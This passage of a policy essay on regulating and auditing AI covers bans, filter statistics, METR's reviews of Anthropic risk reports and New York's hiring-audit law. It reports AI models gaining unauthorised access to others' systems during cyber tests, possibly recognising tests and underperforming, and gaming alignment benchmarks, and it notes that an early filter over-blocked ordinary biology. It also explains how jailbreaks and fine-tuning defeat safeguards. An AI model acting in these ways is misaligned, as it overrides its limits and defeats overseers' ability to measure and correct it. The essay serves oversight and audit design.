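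Biology seems to allow a finer adjustment. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut suggests the first version blocked a lot of ordinary biology. Dangerous biology has a specialist vocabulary, which makes it easier to identify both when filtering a deployed model and when cleaning training data.

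### How bad is a jailbreak?

A single success rate treats every failure alike, though a jailbreak that produces a rude joke matters less than one that produces a working attack on a hospital. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks, based on:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
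- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

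Comparing a model with others already available makes sense for deciding which problem to fix first, but it is riskier as a legal standard because the baseline moves with the market. Anthropic applies the same idea when it tries to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. As open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro improve, Anthropic has less to block. Google DeepMind's allowance for rival models has the same weakness. In both cases, the least careful supplier helps set the standard for the others.

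### How each kind of ban would treat the pair

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and that Mythos 5.2 hacks well enough to meet the legislature's definition of such AI.

| Rule | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ban | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Purpose ban | Lawful | Lawful, if the ban exempts authorised security testing |
| Use ban | Lawful to supply; the attacker is liable | Lawful to supply; the attacker is liable |
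| Safeguard condition | Lawful if the filters are good enough | Depends on whether vetting customers counts as a safeguard |

A capability ban on *models* could not distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Fable, because they are the same model. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, and that result is evidence about Fable too. If the ban covered *systems*, Anthropic could argue that Fable, including its filters, is unable to carry out an attack. That argument would fail once somebody found a jailbreak, and the product could suddenly become unlawful without any change to it.

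A ban on hacking ability would also take away help with a lot of useful work, since the same model provides both. In a trial that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

A carelessly drafted purpose ban on supplying AI "for hacking" would cover Mythos, the version Anthropic offers to vetted customers whose jobs include breaking into computers, but not Fable, the version anybody can buy. Fable is a general product for coding, science and finance, so its purpose is easy to defend. Congress dealt with a similar problem by exempting security testing from its ban on tools for breaking digital locks.

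A use ban leaves both versions on sale, and Anthropic's monitoring would help enforce it. By default, Fable customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. An investigator who learned of an attack within that time might find the attacker's requests, but an attack discovered three months later could be much harder to trace.

Only the safeguard condition depends on what separates Fable from Mythos. For Fable, the dispute would be about error rates, as it would be under the EU's "reasonable and adequate" standard for sexual images. For Mythos, it would be about who gets access. A verification programme tries to ensure that the person who receives an attack has a good reason to want it, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing one. That seems a reasonable safeguard for hacking tools, which honest professionals need, but it wouldn't work for child abuse images,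 which no customer should receive. A legislature that wants to permit restricted versions should therefore say so explicitly.

### What a filter can't see

Fable's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they also involve something like malware, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these topics. Suppose the salesman asks for "a warm, persuasive call script for a funeral plan, for customers over 75". A filter could reasonably allow this request. The script becomes manipulative if he adds a false deadline on the phone, but the filter has no access to the call.

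A request that states its harmful purpose is easier to catch. If the salesman asks for a script that exploits an old woman's fear of burdening her children, the model can decline, and training it to do so needn't make it much worse at writing honest sales copy.

A landlord's request to rate his tenants could look the same as a housing charity's request to find tenants who need help. The provider could block all ratings of people, which would also stop the charity, or it could ask what the ratings are for, which would stop only landlords who answer honestly. When harm depends on what someone does with the output after the conversation, safeguards can reduce careless misuse, but a use ban has to address deliberate misuse.

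### The pause on new releases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive argues that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He also announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage describing the classifiers as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

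Fable 5.2 stayed on sale, so Anthropic evidently considers its current filters good enough for that model but not for a stronger one. A safeguard condition should work this way, because one failure in ten thousand may be tolerable if it gives an amateur a slightly better phishing email, but not if it gives an expert a new way to shut down hospitals. A regulator that approved a filter once and let the company reuse it on every later model would overlook this difference in harm.

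The pause is also voluntary, and Anthropic sets the standard for ending it. Amodei wants legislation to require testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Without a law like that, a rival with weaker filters can release an equally capable model the next day.

A rule about supply would not address the risk from a model that a company uses only internally. The company has not supplied the model to anyone, so most of the safeguard conditions discussed so far would not apply. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

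### Why the filters disappear when the weights are public

Requests to Fable go to computers that Anthropic controls, where the company's classifiers can check them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but the user doesn't have to run it. The developer also has no accounts to check and no conversations to monitor.

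Refusal training does come with the download, since it is part of the weights. But the user can fine-tune the model, and Qi and colleagues showed how little fine-tuning can be enough to undo it. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, it would in effect be publishing Mythos without the vetting.

Theft of a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This decision was separate from the pause on releases. When a model's safeguards are mostly outside its weights, protecting the weights from theft is also a safeguard, and a legal standard that considered only filters would overlook it.

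Open-weight developers also can't fix a mistake for every user at once, the way Anthropic did when it brought Fable 5 back with a better classifier. Measures taken before release, such as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, therefore matter more.

A safeguard condition can still apply to a company that builds a product on an open-weight model. If a software firm runs Kimi on its own servers and offers it to customers, it can add classifiers, check identities and close accounts, so a regulator can hold it to the same standard as Anthropic. The condition would protect the public from misuse by the firm's customers, but not from misuse by someone who downloads the model and runs it at home.

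## What auditors can establish about a capability, a safeguard and a use

An auditor checking whether people follow a rule about AI might examine what a model can do, how well a product's safeguards work, or what a customer did with the product. Each check needs different evidence, and each can produce a reassuring result that is wrong.

| | Capability | Safeguard | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone get this model to do X? | How often, and how easily, do people get X from this product? | Did this person or firm do X with it? |
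| Evidence | Attempts to bring the ability out, including further training | Test requests, attacks by skilled testers, records of complaints and repairs | Logs, the resulting decisions, interviews with the deployer |
| Possible pass mark | No success at a stated level after a stated amount of effort | A failure rate below a stated maximum, and no repeatable way around the safeguard within a stated number of expert hours | Every sampled decision is lawful, and the auditor has checked the records for gaps |
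| Main way it misleads | The testers did not try hard enough | Attackers behave differently from the test requests | The firm leaves out the uses that matter |

The pass marks are only suggestions, because the AI laws of the EU, the UK and the American states mostly leave them open.

### Why a failed test proves little about a capability

If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software without being given the answer, the auditor knows that the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, lacked a tool or run out of time. It may also have recognised the test and underperformed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

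An auditor can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in a thousand attempts. An auditor who makes thirty attempts will see no success 97% of the time. But an attacker who has a program to check whether each attempt worked can run the model several thousand times and keep the successes. A report that the model failed therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts.

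An auditor may also lack tasks hard enough to find the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR, the evaluation organisation, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks and wrote that it would need more hard ones to do so. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its evidence included mistakes it had seen the model make, the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. Such evidence can reasonably support an expert's opinion, but it would be a weak basis for certifying that a model complies with a capability ban.

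For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. This kind of arrangement gives the public a second opinion on the company's evidence, but few independent measurements.

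A law that forbids models "able" to do something therefore requires auditors to prove that a model cannot do it. As with unlearned models, the law could specify how hard testers must try, for example 200 hours of expert work and $50,000 of fine-tuning. A fixed amount becomes outdated as people find better techniques, so a regulator would have to revise it regularly. A company could also prepare its model for exactly the attempts the law describes, so the auditor should keep some methods secret until the test.

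### What weights, fine-tuning and internal records add

The simplest form of access is *black-box* access, which lets an auditor send requests and read the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. An auditor can also use it to test the system in new situations, instead of relying on records of old ones.

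Others argued that year that auditors needed much more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case for access to a model's inner workings and to information about how the company developed it. Each kind of access helps to explain a failed test:

- With the *weights*, an auditor can look inside the model for knowledge that does not appear in its answers. The auditor can also use the model's own calculations to search for inputs that bring an ability out.
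- With *fine-tuning*, an auditor can find out how much further training it takes to bring an ability out.
- *Internal records*, such as lists of training data, earlier test results and incident reports, can show an auditor where to look. They can also reveal that the company already got a better result than the auditor did.

In the unlearning experiments by Che and colleagues, an auditor who could only prompt the models would have passed several that displayed the unlearned capability again after a little fine-tuning.

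*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes grading these differences into four assurance levels, with more confidence in the conclusions at higher levels. A first-level audit typically lasts a few weeks. The auditor can query several versions of the model through an API and gets a limited amount of non-public information. A second-level audit takes months or longer. The auditor gets partial access to the system's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, subsets of the training data, internal safety documents and interviews with staff.

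The second level also lets the auditor examine all the safeguards and remove them. This is especially useful for a general-purpose model, because an auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell whether a request failed because the model wasn't capable enough or because a filter blocked it. Auditors with this access can measure the model's capability with the filter off, then turn it on to measure what customers can get.

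Deeper access seems to help in practice. METR wrote in its June 2026 progress report that it had been able to put limits on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. But every additional person with access to weights or trade secrets could leak them. Casper and colleagues discussed technical, physical and legal protections against this, and some are now in use. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems with almost the same rights as its own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They work on company hardware, in space the company provides, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

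### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then assesses how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent the harm if they were. Anthropic is less sure about some of the safeguards. It considers catastrophic harm from one kind of unknown misalignment only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

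Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

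A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities soon goes out of date. If Anthropic's next model is much more capable, the main reason for thinking the risk is low no longer applies, even if the safeguards are just as good. A regulator who read only "the risk is low" would not know this. Any audit report should therefore state what its conclusion depends on and which changes to the model would invalidate it.

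The pace of change makes this a practical problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered a different danger, AI that automates research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has also shown that an auditor can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it, and the reverse. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, which is different from finding that the risk was high. A law that relies on audits should specify what happens in such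 a case. It would be sensible to treat a poorly supported safety claim as a failure until the company produces better evidence.

Outsiders have much less evidence than auditors do. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions and prompted only minor changes to wording and method, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to publish may be tempted to soften a criticism.

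For a larger project, METR had much better access but could publish less of what it saw. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

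Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could increase the danger that the audit is about. The table also helps, because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently, and nobody outside can find out. A government could reduce this problem by letting a second auditor, or the regulator's own staff, see the same evidence under a duty of secrecy. They should also see both versions of the company's report, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), to judge whether the cuts mislead the public.

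The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that models learned in training to game them. This is a strong objection to certifying a whole model as safe, but it applies less to narrow claims that an auditor can test now, such as that a particular filter blocks a particular kind of request.

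### What 3,000 clean trials establish about a safeguard

Suppose a company has a filter that is meant to block requests for malware. An auditor sends it 3,000 such requests, and it blocks all of them. This sounds excellent, but the filter could still fail occasionally. If each request has a probability *p* of getting through, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

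(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If a filter doesn't fail in any of an audit's 3,000 trials, the auditor can be fairly confident that its true failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, because a filter with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such audits. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials can't establish this.

If the company receives 10 million relevant requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day. The table shows how the bound changes if the auditor does see some failures.

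| Failures in 3,000 trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows among 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 35,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 57,000 |

The auditor would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that no more than one request in 10 million gets through. A computer could send that many requests, but a person or an AI model would also have to judge whether each reply is harmful. An AI judge that misses one harmful reply in a thousand could miss some of the failures the auditor is looking for.

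Only the company can see how many relevant requests it gets, so an auditor needs access to its traffic records. The regulator then has to decide how many failures are acceptable, which the EU's "reproducible outcome" test for nudification leaves open.

An auditor should also send harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would stop all malware requests but make the product unusable. Some tests are illegal. A British auditor may have to wait to test whether a model will produce child abuse images until ministers create the promised defence for authorised testers.

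### Why deliberate misuse breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that the result of each trial is independent of the others. These assumptions are nearly true for careless users, who ask for what they want in their own words and most of whom give up when the chatbot refuses.

Someone determined to misuse the chatbot, however, rewords his request after a refusal and keeps whatever seems to work. Once he finds a jailbreak, he can reuse it or post it online. Suppose that a certain trick works nearly every time, but none of the auditor's 3,000 requests used it. The filter may let nothing through while nobody knows the trick, then fail on close to 100% of the requests from 10,000 people who copy it the day it is published. The auditor's bound of 0.1% doesn't apply to those requests, because it covers only the kind of requests the auditor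 sampled.

The auditor's own tests may also violate the assumption. Suppose the 3,000 requests are 30 ideas, each worded in 100 slightly different ways. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. An audit report should therefore give the number of distinct approaches as well as the total number of requests.

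Testing a safeguard against deliberate misuse takes skilled people who are trying to get around it. They should be free to adapt to each refusal, and they should report how long they took to find a method that others could repeat. The UK's AI Security Institute already measures expert time this way. This test has the same weakness as a capability test, because a team that finds nothing in 200 hours may have missed something. But it measures the effort an attacker would need, which the percentage from the 3,000 trials does not.

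A safeguard also includes what the company does after a failure. An auditor could report a working jailbreak through the company's ordinary complaints channel and time the repair. This would be a useful test of whether the company meets its EU duty to correct reported misuse, and the result would be hard to fake if the company didn't know who sent the report. The auditor would need to repeat all these tests after major updates, since a change to the model or its filters can make the old results irrelevant.

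### What New York's bias audits measure

An auditor who knew everything about a model and its filters still could not tell whether a landlord turned down a tenant because of her politics. Checking that requires auditing how the model is used. New York City has tried something close to this for hiring. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish the results and notify job applicants.

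The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two. Its main measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a supermarket, and the tool helps select 200 of the men and 90 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

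The four-fifths rule, a common test in American employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this threshold or any other. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it, although other laws on discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, or measure whether the tool chooses good workers.

Auditors have a lot of freedom too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law lets them decide what access and evidence they need and how to interpret the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with data reliability, the choice of metrics and which groups the audits include. They work for an auditing company that sells a tool for these audits, but their concerns are consistent with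 the published reports. The rules allow an auditor to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers make the ratios unreliable. Published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, many for indigenous groups.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

A hiring tool is covered only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of the following:

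- relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's decision.

Suppose two shops paste their job applications into the same general chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants. One shop interviews the top five without looking any further, so the law applies to it, but not to the other, which gives the ranking the same weight as the applicants' experience. No test of the chatbot could distinguish the two shops. Each shop decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

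Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The team found published audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

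The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool. It might use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply, or it might have sent its notices by email after people applied. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied when the team contacted them, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's employers.

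The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, although it may just have stopped using the tool in New York.

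Lawyers could have good reason to advise employers to keep a bad audit secret. The city's penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a continuous violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Employers with bad results must therefore choose between a modest fine and publishing evidence that others could use against them. Wright and colleagues could not prove that this explains the missing audits, but the incentive is obvious. Giving the audits to a regulator in confidence would reduce the problem, and so would a pass mark, because employers could not comply just by publishing a bad result.

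### How the city enforced the law

When Wright and colleagues studied the law, enforcement relied on complaints, and job applicants often had no way to know they had grounds for one. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent complaint handling, incomplete records and little proactive enforcement among the audit's findings for July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

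The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city about the law, operators sent only three to the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 when they looked at the same companies.

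The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department could have found many more problems with the evidence it already had. Better training and clearer procedures might fix that, but they would help less with employers that disclose nothing. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't reveal their use of AI or post their audits. The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

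Self-reporting is a problem for the city's own AI too. City & State (2026) reports that the Comptroller criticised the city in another audit for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That is encouraging, but the number can't show how many tools the agencies left out.

### Records, access and a duty to disclose

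New York's experience suggests that auditing a use has to begin with a duty to disclose it. A landlord who uses a chatbot to choose tenants would have to tell the regulator and the applicants, however much weight he gives the chatbot's ranking. This duty would cover some trivial uses, but it would make it harder for him to argue that the law does not apply. A regulator could limit the burden by asking small landlords for a short declaration and requiring full audits only of larger ones.

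The auditor then needs logs that include, for each applicant, the information entered into the chatbot, its answer, the landlord's decision and his reasons.

An auditor checking for unlawful social scoring would have to examine individual decisions, which these logs would make possible. New York's impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether one tenant lost her flat unfairly. With forty flats, the sample would also usually be too small for a reliable ratio. But a review of individual decisions can miss a slight bias that appears only across thousands of applicants, so a large letting agency might need both tests.

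A landlord could delete an embarrassing chatbot conversation, so the auditor needs access to more than the landlord's files. The landlord might have let twelve flats but kept records for only nine. The auditor could compare the records with leases and bank statements, interview staff and contact rejected applicants. The chatbot's provider might also have a copy of the conversations, if it hasn't deleted them yet.

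Even an organisation that wants complete records can overlook some. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company discovered this set in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

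The fourth incident came to light because an outside auditor was going to receive the files, which is a good reason to let auditors choose which records they see. An auditor can read a landlord's forty conversations in an afternoon, but needs software to search the conversations held by a large provider of a general-purpose model, and the software may miss relevant ones.

Keeping logs for auditors also reduces privacy. Complete logs of tenant screening would contain the private messages and finances of people who never agreed to an audit, and a provider that kept every conversation would hold far more private information. It seems reasonable to require detailed logs from businesses that make decisions about other people, with limits on who may read them and how long they are kept. Requiring them from everyone who uses a chatbot at home would be much harder to justify.
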